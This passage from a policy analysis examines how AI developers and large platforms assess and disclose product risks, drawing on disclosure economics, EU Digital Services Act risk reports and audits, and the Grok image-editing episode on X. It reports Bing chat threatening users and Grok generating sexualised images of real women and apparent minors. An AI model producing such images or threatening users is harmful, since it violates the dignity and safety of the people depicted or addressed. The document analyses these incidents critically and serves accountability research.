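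These conditions mostly don't hold for AI. If they did, a vague risk assessment would hurt a firm as much as a terrible one. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list the assumptions behind unraveling, which include a single scale of quality, fully informed sellers, free disclosure and buyers who draw sensible conclusions from silence. An image generator may block nudity reliably but do badly at preventing racist caricatures, so no single score describes its safety. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why even the makers of less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm from smoking. A developer with a relatively safe model might stay quiet for the same reason, if publishing its results would frighten people away from AI in general.

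A firm can also hide bad news when outsiders don't know how much it knows. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings. One explanation Dye gave is that outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so a manager with bad news benefits from keeping quiet.

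The more outsiders doubt that a firm knows its own safety score, the more low scores it can hide. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the firm knows its score. They judge a silent firm by the average score of all silent firms, some ignorant and some hiding bad results. In equilibrium that average is about 41, so an informed firm publishes a score above 41 and withholds a lower one. If outsiders are 90% sure that the firm knows its score, the cut-off drops to about 24. If they are certain, it drops to zero, which is Grossman's result.

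One advantage of integration is that a firm that owns the network and logs every request to its model can hardly claim not to know how people misuse the model. Readers should therefore treat missing information about misuse in its assessment as a bad sign, and a worse one than the same gap in an assessment by a small developer that sells through an API.

Real readers seem less suspicious than the theory requires. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran laboratory experiments in which one player had information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and how much they withheld depended closely on what they believed about the other players, according to Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*. People in a simple game had a better chance of noticing that information was missing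 than readers of a long risk report do.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesperson reports as many of the most favourable results as the buyer can take in. The buyer knows this and discounts them, but never sees the rest. A developer is in much the same position if it has two hundred test results and its reader will look at only ten, and making the report longer wouldn't help that reader.

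An even bigger difference from AI is that these disclosure models assume the person who reads the disclosure also suffers if the product is bad. Someone buying a box of apples cares how many are in it. But someone who wants to alter a stranger's photograph may not care how well an AI model's filter protects the stranger, and may even prefer a weak one. The firm then loses few sales by staying silent, so pressure to disclose has to come from advertisers, regulators, courts or users who care about harm to others.

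### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

If a firm's silence doesn't reveal what it knows, a government might order it to publish that information, but the firm can publish only what it has found out. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984; revised version published 1985) is an early analysis of this problem. According to Dranove and Jin, it shows that mandatory disclosure may lead sellers to collect less information. They give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing was free, according to Polinsky and Shavell (2010) in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. A firm may therefore avoid even a free test, because having to disclose the result could cost it a great deal.

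Polinsky and Shavell studied firms that each make a different product and can pay to learn how much harm it will do. Buyers know the general spread of risks but can't see whether a given firm has investigated. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm reveals a low risk and stays silent about a high one. Buyers suspect silent firms and pay them less, but more than they would pay a firm they knew to be high-risk. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that investigates can't stay silent about a high risk. A firm that doesn't investigate does better than under voluntary disclosure, because buyers believe it has no information. Both effects reduce the value of investigating, so fewer firms do it.

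Polinsky and Shavell proved that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more, and some of the extra information is good news, which they publish. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition for when one rule is better than the other.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) was more favourable to mandatory disclosure. In its model, people spend too much on information when disclosure is voluntary, and some of that information is foreknowledge that gets one side a better bargain without making anything more valuable. Requiring sellers to disclose is therefore desirable. In the later model, firms usually gather too little information because they can't capture all of its benefit to buyers. With a straight-line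 demand curve and mandatory disclosure, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. The later model seems closer to AI safety. Knowing how an image filter fails lets engineers repair it, which is worth far more than foreknowledge, and much of the benefit goes to people who never paid the firm.

Liability changes the results. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then work equally well, because buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. The firm still wants to know the risk so it can set its price. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Firms in the model take just enough care to avoid liability, bear none of the remaining harm, and otherwise behave as if there were no liability. An AI developer that can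 satisfy a court by following an industry code would be in a similar position. In the picture button example, the code might improve the filter and also bring *s* close to zero for whatever the filter misses.

Mandatory disclosure would have no such drawback if regulators knew exactly what a firm ought to investigate, because they could require those tests. But they rarely know enough. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but don't require them to test for a heavier rider or check how long the cables last. AI regulators have a harder job, since the product may change every few months. The AI Act's code helps by naming four risks that every signatory must consider, though the firm still chooses much of the method for assessing them.

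Penalizing sellers for withholding information can make them withhold it more often. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who has to compensate buyers if they later discover that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of discovery rises. Buyers know they may be compensated later, so they pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. In Dye's 2015 draft of the paper, the result holds only while the expected damages are smaller than the amount by which buyers overpaid.

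This finding probably doesn't apply to EU fines. The fines go into public budgets, and the people in the altered pictures weren't buying anything, so no customer pays more for a silent firm's product in the hope of compensation. The finding may matter more for a business that buys access to a model under a contract that promises compensation if something goes wrong, because that buyer has less reason to ask difficult questions before signing.

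### What a single owner can do better

The integrated firm has more to lose from delay, but it also has advantages in assessing risk. Any one of them could outweigh that disadvantage.

A firm that both builds and distributes a model has better data for assessing risk, since it can trace a picture from the user's request to any later complaint. It can also offer an image tool to one user in a thousand and measure how people use it instead of guessing. Such a trial can harm real people, so it doesn't replace laboratory testing, but it reveals tricks that paid testers hadn't thought of.

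In the illustration, cheaper data helps only a little. If the integrated firm in the middle column could halve the cost of its test, the share of the harm it must expect to pay before testing is worthwhile would fall only from 17.5% to 16.25%, because most of that threshold comes from the cost of delay. Accuracy may be the larger benefit, since real tests miss some dangers, unlike the perfect test in the illustration. If a separate developer's test caught only half of the dangers, the developer would need to expect to pay 10% of the harm, rather than 7.5%, before testing was worthwhile.

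Fixing the product quickly makes more difference. When the network and the model have different owners, changing the filter may require a contract discussion, a new version of the model and another round of testing by the customer. A single owner can change the filter, the button and the recommendation system together. If that reduced the cost of delay from 20% of the launch's value to 5%, the integrated firm would test if it expected to pay at least 6.25% of the harm. It would then be more willing to test than the separate developer, even though it earns three times as much from the launch and the harm is the same.

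The power to withdraw a product after launch can also weaken a firm's incentive to test it first. Suppose the firm can withdraw the product so fast that the harm from a dangerous launch falls from 400 to 100. Expected harm without a test drops from 40 to 10, but the firm now has less to fear from launching blind, and it won't test unless it expects to bear at least 70% of the harm. It can sensibly launch and see what happens. That may be the right policy for embarrassing chatbot answers, but it is a bad one for harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked recipe for a pathogen or a degrading picture that people have already copied to other sites.

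A company that controls distribution can act quickly when a model misbehaves. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chat feature, built on an OpenAI model, began making threats and declarations of love to some users during long conversations. Within about ten days of launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. Microsoft didn't own OpenAI, so its power to do this came from controlling distribution. A network could switch off an image generator it doesn't own just as quickly. Owning both the model and its distribution helps more when the model itself has to be fixed.

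Responsibility is also clearer when one firm does everything. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), describe AI products as the joint work of several companies connected by flows of data. Each company may see little beyond its immediate suppliers and customers, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the accountability horizon. If a picture button goes wrong in such a chain, the companies may all be telling the truth when the developer says that the network removed a safeguard, the network says that it relied on the developer's tests, and a cloud company in between says that it only ran the software.

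The illustration shows how this can stop anyone from testing. A developer and a separate network each earn 100 from the button, and each expects to pay 7% of a harm of 400, or 28. After a bad result, either company would avoid the 28 but lose 20 to delay, a net gain of 8. If the chance of danger is one in ten, the test is worth 0.8 to each company and costs 1, so neither pays for it. If the two merged, the test would be worth 1.6 to the combined firm, which would run it, so the merger would improve the assessment even though no one at either company had behaved badly.

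A contract could have the same effect. If the two companies split the cost of the test, each would come out 0.3 ahead. But they would have to agree on what to test and trust each other with the results, and each might worry that the other would use them in a later lawsuit. Companies manage this in some other supply chains, such as car parts, where products change more slowly than AI models and the companies have had decades to settle who checks what.

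An integrated firm can also recreate the accountability horizon internally if its model and network teams each assess only their own part. But it can't easily tell a court that another company was responsible. This may be the most reliable way integration encourages honest assessment, because it directly increases the firm's own liability, whereas better data and faster repairs help only if managers choose to use them.

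### A buyer that can refuse

When the developer and the network are separate companies, the network can refuse to distribute the model, a check that common ownership removes. Splitting the integrated firm's 300 into 100 for the developer and 200 for the network, with the harm still at 400, shows how much this matters.

Suppose the network can choose among several image models of similar quality. If one fails its tests, the network uses another and loses only 5% of the value of its launch. It will then pay for a test once it expects to bear 5% of the harm, compared with 17.5% for the integrated firm. Bad results are easier for the network's staff to accept because the model is somebody else's and they have an alternative, so they needn't be more ethical than the staff at the integrated firm.

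The same network is much less useful as a check if it has committed to a single developer. If rejecting the model means a delay that costs 20% of its value, testing is worthwhile only if the network expects to bear at least 12.5% of the harm. That threshold is still lower than the integrated firm's, though at a 10% share neither would test. A network that has announced a launch date, or invested billions in the developer, may be in roughly this position.

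Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve important releases of OpenAI's models. Kevin Roose reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (*The New York Times*, 2024) that Microsoft had tested in India in 2022 a version of Bing containing the unreleased GPT-4, without first getting the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that it had.

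The companies had separate shareholders, separate chief executives and a formal approval process, yet a test on real users went ahead without approval. Microsoft, as the distributor, should have been the cautious buyer, but it was the one in a hurry because its search engine was far behind Google's and it had a rare chance to catch up. One small test can't show how often such boards fail, and it seems to have done little direct harm. Still, it suggests that separate ownership provides a check only if the distributor is also willing to wait.

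Having separate companies build and distribute the model may still have helped the story come out. People at OpenAI had their own reasons to object when Microsoft skipped a step that both companies had agreed to. In a single firm, the same episode might have been a disagreement between two departments that a shared boss could settle quickly. Even so, the public didn't hear about the test until well over a year later, far too late to affect the launch.

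Even a buyer willing to test a model is a limited safety check. It protects its own brand and customers, so it may overlook harm to other people. It usually can't examine how the developer trained the model. If the developer promises to cover legal claims, the buyer is less exposed and has less reason to test. Like a seller, a buyer may also prefer not to know about a model's risks, because a bad test result in its files could help someone sue it after a launch.

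An integrated firm usually still depends on some outside companies. X needs Apple's and Google's app stores to reach most phones, and advertisers can withdraw their money from any network. Google supplies models to Apple, which has its own brand to protect and therefore a reason to test some of the same technology that Google puts in its own products. If Apple found a fault in a shared model, Google might have to fix it everywhere. But Apple has no reason to test what happens when Google connects that model to YouTube's recommendations, and even if Apple did test this, it could not delay the launch.

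## How good are the risk reports that large platforms publish?

A company with little financial reason to look for danger might still look, out of conscience or habit. Reports from Europe now make it possible to check this, because the DSA has required the largest platforms to assess their own risks since 2023. Most of the published reports cover social networks, online shops and search engines rather than AI models, but the arrangement is much the same. A company rates the dangers of a product that earns it money, and an auditor paid by the company checks the work.

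In late November 2024, 19 providers published their first assessments and audits, and several groups have since analyzed these and later reports. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) focused on Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and compared the companies' claims with outside research and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) covered the whole round. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) scored what seven services wrote about elections and public debate in the next round. *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), covers fundamental rights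 in three years of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

Most of these reviewers campaign for stricter rules, so they were unlikely to be generous. They also worked from the redacted public versions of the reports. X, for instance, blacked out a whole table showing how often it acted on posts in each EU language, according to *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement* (Sullivan, 2025). That paper is a useful check on the campaigners because Sullivan runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an association of technology companies.

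Sullivan agrees with them on much, including that the companies wrote "defensively" for regulators, knowing that litigants would read the reports too. But Sullivan puts more of the blame on the Commission, which declined to tell companies what a good assessment looks like. Sullivan also sees more value in the reports. Apple's App Store report, for example, explains how the store works for both users and developers, which most users would struggle to learn elsewhere.

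### Plenty about users, little about design

Nearly every reviewer complains that platforms write at length about what users post and very little about how their own design affects it. Snap, which runs Snapchat, devoted seven pages of its first assessment to physical and mental well-being, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that almost all of it was about harmful content. Snap didn't consider its disappearing messages, its map of users' locations, or Quick Add, a feature that recommended adults to minors as contacts.

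X at least acknowledged that heavy use might raise the risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm, but the safeguard it listed was a rule against encouraging suicide. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group observes that this safeguard does little about heavy use, and a teenager can still scroll until three in the morning without breaking any rule.

One possible reason for the gap is money. Deleting a user's abusive post costs a platform very little, whereas making its feed easier to put down reduces viewing time and advertising revenue. Another possible reason is that companies already had content rules, staff to enforce them and published figures on how many posts they removed, so they reused this material. The group found that the vast majority of the data in the reports was already public, and that the first half of the Google Search report described general good works with no clear link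 to the DSA.

Liberties and EPD scored the second round of reports, published in November 2025, on four benchmarks. They used a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", with "limited" in the middle.

| | Analysis of design | Breadth of risks to public debate | Can outsiders judge the safeguards? | Openness about staff and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
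| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

No company scored above the midpoint on any criterion, and none scored above "weak" on whether outsiders can judge its safeguards. These scores are the judgements of two advocacy groups on one subject, so a one-grade difference between companies means little.

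These reviews don't show whether owning an AI model makes a platform's self-assessment worse. Google, Meta and X all belong to companies that build leading models. The other two platforms in the table are a poor comparison group, because LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, also develops AI models. Snap doesn't compete at the frontier of AI, and its assessment neglected design in the same way, so the fault seems to come with self-assessment in general.

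### Ratings that nobody outside can check

Most platforms rate each risk twice, once without safeguards (the inherent risk) and once with them (the residual risk), but their methods vary widely. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a paper from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, compares the first two rounds of social media reports. Google used no severity scale, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. A "medium" rating on one platform therefore can't be compared with a "medium" on another.

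Meta's 2024 ratings of the risk that remains after safeguards depend heavily on how well those safeguards work. On a five-tier scale, Facebook rated child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before safeguards, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2. After safeguards, it rated all three at tier 2. Taken literally, these ratings mean that Facebook's safeguards lower the worst of these risks by three tiers and have no measurable effect on intellectual property infringement. That may be right, since Meta surely works harder to prevent child abuse, but the published report gives readers no figures to check how well the safeguards work.

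According to the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, companies said they left such figures out because the data could reveal trade secrets or help people evade the safeguards, and because the DSA doesn't expressly require disclosure. The concerns about trade secrets and evasion have some merit, but they justify withholding less than the companies claim. The group suggests that a platform could publish which quarter of the range each ranking signal's weight falls in, rather than the exact weight. And it's hard to see how anyone could abuse a count of users who changed a default setting, or a before-and-after figure for time spent on the app.

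Even a true statement in a risk report can mislead if it comes without figures. Google listed panels offering help in a crisis among YouTube's safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, then simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a first video about eating disorders. One in three of the videos YouTube recommended next contained harmful eating-disorder content, and the group found the crisis panels in only two of the 27 EU countries. One simulated child is weak evidence about recommendations in general, but the absence of panels is easier to establish because it only requires checking whether each country has them.

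Companies can also weaken safeguards after taking credit for them. X listed blocking as a protection against gender-based violence, then changed the feature in 2024 so that blocked accounts could still see a user's public posts. Meta cited its policies protecting women from abuse before loosening its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025.

A frank risk rating may hurt the company that gives it. In its 2023 report, X rated its residual risks for elections and terrorist content as "high", and the Commission opened proceedings against it that December. Sullivan suggests that regulators may have found a "high" residual risk unacceptable, particularly as X had listed only a few short safeguards beside it. The Commission had other concerns, such as X's neglect of smaller languages. Still, a compliance officer who compared X's treatment with that of a company reporting "medium" would conclude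 that a lower rating is safer.

The European Board for Digital Services, on which national regulators sit, could have exposed weak ratings in its first yearly overview, published in 2025. The DSA asks the Board to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best practices for reducing them. Watolla shows that the Board mostly listed risks and safeguards under the law's own headings, without saying which risks were worst, where they recurred or whether any safeguard worked. Watolla also faults the Board for covering only harms that have already happened, but this looks mistaken, because the sentence quoted from the Board's report appears to exclude those harms. The Board also said it was not judging compliance. Liberties and EPD worry that companies will take the Board's restraint as a sign that small procedural changes are enough.

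### Some improvement

The reports now come out sooner. In November 2024 the Commission said it expected companies to publish the current year's report, which is more than the text of the law requires. At least a dozen services had published their 2026 reports by the start of December 2026.

Companies also name more of the risks. Google had already acknowledged in its first report that YouTube's design might encourage behavioural addiction in children, and listed measures such as bedtime reminders and switching off autoplay on supervised accounts. In the second round, LinkedIn considered whether its design could worsen harm, but largely concluded that its professional character protects it. ECNL found some progress over three years, but still found vague statements, irrelevant metrics, and little attention to differences between EU countries and languages in reports that often exceed 100 pages.

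Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, searched the newest reports with an AI tool that *Tech Policy Press* built for the purpose. Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat added two risks: children under 13 getting onto the app and criminals recruiting minors through it. Most companies called generative AI an emerging threat in 2025, and they now discuss it in connection with every kind of harm. The tool looks for exact words, so it can miss passages that use different ones. It is also better at showing that a company has raised a subject than how well the company has dealt with it.

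Official guidance may have contributed to the progress on children, but it can't fully explain it. The Commission also issued guidelines on elections in 2024, and Liberties and EPD found no substantive change in the election sections published the following year. Companies still gave no baseline figures and didn't explain why they chose one safeguard over another. Guidance seems more likely to get companies to write about a topic than to measure it.

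### What the auditors left out

In the first round of yearly audits, three of the Big Four accounting firms audited seven of the eight social media platforms. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat; KPMG audited TikTok; and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. FTI Consulting audited X. Daniel Holznagel, who read most of these audit reports for the DSA Observatory, found them long, repetitive and unambitious.

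The strangest feature of the audits was that two of them gave no conclusion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. These duties were among 14 provisions that EY left without a conclusion in its audit of Facebook, and six that KPMG left in its audit of TikTok. In both cases the Commission was already investigating the platform. EY reasoned that it couldn't have enough evidence to reach an opinion because the investigation might turn up significant contrary evidence, though it also said that Meta had cooperated fully. Readers therefore learned least about the parts of the law where regulators most suspected a breach. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that permits auditors to withhold a conclusion for this reason. FTI did reach one on X's risk assessment while an investigation was open, reporting no evidence that X had carried out its assessments "in a robust and effective way".

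Where the auditors reached conclusions, they tested little. To check that Facebook acknowledges complaints about illegal content, EY inspected a submission and confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt. Holznagel saw no sign of large-scale tests, such as sending in many complaints and timing the responses. When auditing YouTube's risk assessment, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons for the scores, but apparently didn't form its own view of how dangerous YouTube was. It gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers. The auditors therefore gave little scrutiny to recommendation systems, which the platforms' own assessments had also largely passed over.

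EY's contract with Meta also said that EY would not give opinions on what the law means. As criteria, EY used the DSA's text and added Meta's own definitions of vague words where Meta had supplied them. The audits therefore disclosed that Facebook defines "timely" handling of an appeal as 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as doing so seven times in a year. These disclosures are valuable, and Holznagel counts them among the few real revelations in the audits.

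In the auditors' defence, they normally work to independent criteria, and here there were none. Sullivan writes that companies, auditors and campaigners all warned the Commission about this before it issued the audit rules, but it declined to supply any criteria. Auditors therefore used their own judgment, and were not always lenient. Wikipedia was the only service to avoid a negative conclusion altogether, yet its auditor said the faults it found might have justified one if the Commission had established a practice to follow.

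An auditor can also give an unfavorable opinion of the company that pays it. Pornhub refused again in 2026 to verify the age of everyone who visits the site, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger the privacy of adults. FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running, according to Scott and Jahangir. Both companies that FTI judged notably severely already had poor reputations with regulators, and X may have complied less than its rivals, so these audits don't show that FTI would have failed Facebook too. An unfavorable opinion also may not change much, since Pornhub received the same rating two years in a row and kept its policy.

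### What investigators found

Investigators can demand internal documents that neither reviewers nor the public will see. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) set out a case about endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. An app's servers record this information anyway, so TikTok would hardly need a research programme to find it. If the Commission is right, TikTok's risk assessment left out signs that it could easily have included.

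TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" in a statement to Gizmodo. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest the evidence before any final decision.

A second case, in November, concerned what officials call rabbit holes. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed keeps recommending similar videos to people who linger on videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and deliberately chose material that was legal and within TikTok's own rules (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They concluded that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its assessments but hadn't analysed them properly. TikTok again rejected the findings, this time calling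 them "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

TikTok's 2025 report is public, so readers can partly judge this dispute themselves. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the report. In it, TikTok discusses "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeated viewing may harm people even when each video is acceptable. This improves on its 2023 report, which barely touched the subject. But TikTok gives a single rating to the whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. That rating falls from medium-high to medium after safeguards.

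The evidence for that drop is weak. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that break up runs of similar videos, but the lower rating is based on counts of videos that TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The models work on videos that TikTok doesn't remove. As Isola points out, removal counts can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth video in a row on the same theme.

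TikTok may have had much better evidence. An internal review, which Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes, showed that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in 2022. Whatever the ethics, comparing users who have a safeguard with users who don't is the standard way to learn whether it works. The experiment predates TikTok's duties under the DSA, and its results may not apply to the current models. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute had recommended that assessments include summaries of product experiments like this one.

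Meta faces similar accusations. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reported a finding in July about the addictive design of both apps. On 3 December the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) added a case about scam advertisements, in which Meta allegedly failed to properly assess the severity or probability of the risk. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged through the first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram. The yearly cycle is supposed to make companies learn from the previous year, but these reports suggest that a company can complete it without doing so.

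Regulators have moved much faster when an assessment was missing. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that let users earn rewards such as gift vouchers by watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not first assessed the risks, above all addiction, and demanded the assessment. After TikTok missed the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok paused them two days later, and by 5 August it had given a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

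The TikTok Lite case took 105 days and ended in a commitment, so the Commission never ruled on whether TikTok had broken the law. The rabbit-hole case needed more than two years to reach even a preliminary finding. Officials can quickly establish whether a document exists, but they need experts, internal data and thousands of videos to show that it is inadequate. A company that wants to launch on time is therefore safer with a poor assessment than with none. Meta seems to have understood this. When it planned to replace professional fact-checking with notes written by users, it promptly sent the Commission an ad hoc assessment, as Sullivan recounts.

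### What the companies already knew

Leaked and court-disclosed documents let readers compare more directly what a company wrote for the public with what its staff had found. TikTok's first assessment listed a tool for limiting daily screen time as a safeguard for minors. Internal documents disclosed in American litigation showed that the tool had little effect on the time teenagers spent on the app, and that staff hadn't expected much. Leaked Facebook research concluded that the platform's own recommendations accounted for 64% of the joins to violent extremist groups. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group contrasts this finding with Meta's assessments, which tend to define risks as violations of its rules for users.

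Meta's research on young people is the best-known example. A slide from 2019, which the press published in 2021, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It added that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The exception was body image, so the reply is fair but incomplete.

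Lawsuits later revealed a 2021 survey of Instagram users in which 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous week. Meta replied that surveys measure users' perceptions, while its published figures on harmful content measure something different. Meta is right about this difference, which is also a reason to publish both.

In Project Mercury, a 2020 study of Facebook users in general, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. A brief by American school districts, unsealed in November 2025, alleged that Meta then stopped the research and withheld the results. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had picked quotations to mislead. Participants in such a study know they have given up the app and may report feeling better because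 they expect to, but if that was Meta's concern, it could have run a better study.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Meta disputed both verdicts. Its settlement with the states that August did not resolve what the research proved.

Facebook's 95-page 2024 assessment for the EU uses the phrase "problematic use" once, as background to a safeguard. The Commission may have seen more in the unpublished version, but a reader of the public one would struggle to guess that Meta had ever studied problematic use. Meta's experience also gives other companies a reason not to do such research, since the studies that did Meta the most public damage were ones it had chosen to conduct.

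## How have platforms assessed AI that they built themselves?

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users edit pictures on the network with Grok. Users could already tag the @Grok account in a reply, and it would post the edited picture in the same public thread. X didn't ask permission from the people in the photographs or from whoever had posted them. Users began telling Grok to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some did the same with photographs of children. Apart from the numbers, this case matches the earlier examples of a picture button, and the network and the model belonged to the same group.

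X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The company then admitted to "lapses in safeguards", according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. X next limited the image tool to paying subscribers. By 14 January 2026 it had announced that @Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* quotes the company as saying that this applied to subscribers too. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days earlier.

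Musk wrote in mid-January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and suggested that any failures came from users hacking the prompts. His denial covered only naked images of minors, but many of the disputed pictures showed people in underwear or swimwear.

The changes on X had a large effect. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, collected 20,000 images that @Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January. According to its report, *AI-Generated Image Abuse*, about half showed people, mostly women, in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. X could evidently reduce the share within two or three weeks of the first complaints, which fits the argument that a single owner can fix a product quickly. It also suggests that X could have set similar limits from the first day.

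AI Forensics, working with *Wired*, found that people could make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding images of suspected minors made with Grok Imagine, the company's image and video tool. The DSA didn't cover the website or the app, as AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* points out, so pressure on X left the same capability available elsewhere in the group. A network that bought its model from another company could drop the model, but it wouldn't normally have a second outlet of its own to send users to.

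### How many images?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in the eleven days from 29 December, and used an AI tool to help classify them. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which scales up to three million images. In 101 of the sampled images, the sexualised person appeared to be a child. Scaling up gives

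101 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number would be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Classification adds more doubt, because it is hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19. The researchers also didn't examine the prompts, so they couldn't say how many images were edits of real photographs, how many originals were already sexualised, or whether anyone had consented. *The New York Times* estimated more cautiously that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images in nine days were sexualised images of women.

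Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied X's risk reports, writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This is too strong, since the number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and countries differ on which sexualised images of children are illegal. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would still have generated more than two thousand such images in eleven days.

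### What X had written in its risk reports

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok. The reports support this, but the omission is less serious in X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023), which dates from September of that year, before Grok launched in November.

X's second report, *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2024), describes the network around 30 June 2024, some weeks after Grok became available to paying users in the EU. Its contents page lists a special section on generative AI and gender-based violence, about fake images of the singer Taylor Swift. Sexual fakes of Swift had spread on X in January 2024, and people had reportedly made them with a Microsoft tool. So X had already studied this kind of harm as something that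 other companies' AI produced and its own users shared.

The third report, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, is harder to excuse. During that period, X opened Grok to non-paying users and let people summon it by tagging it in a reply. In May 2025, the news site *404 Media* reported that when users publicly asked Grok to undress women, it replied with pictures of them in underwear or bikinis. Yet the published text of X (2025) never mentions Grok. It acknowledges "a few incidents - both on and off-platform" in which AI tools had raised the risk of gender-based abuse, but describes such content as something people create and "may then" spread on the network. X blacked out parts of the report, including some of its plans for reducing illegal content, so the Commission may have read more than the public has.

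In this report, X could have assessed the feature that was already answering requests to undress people, but not the edit button, which came six months after the period the report covers.

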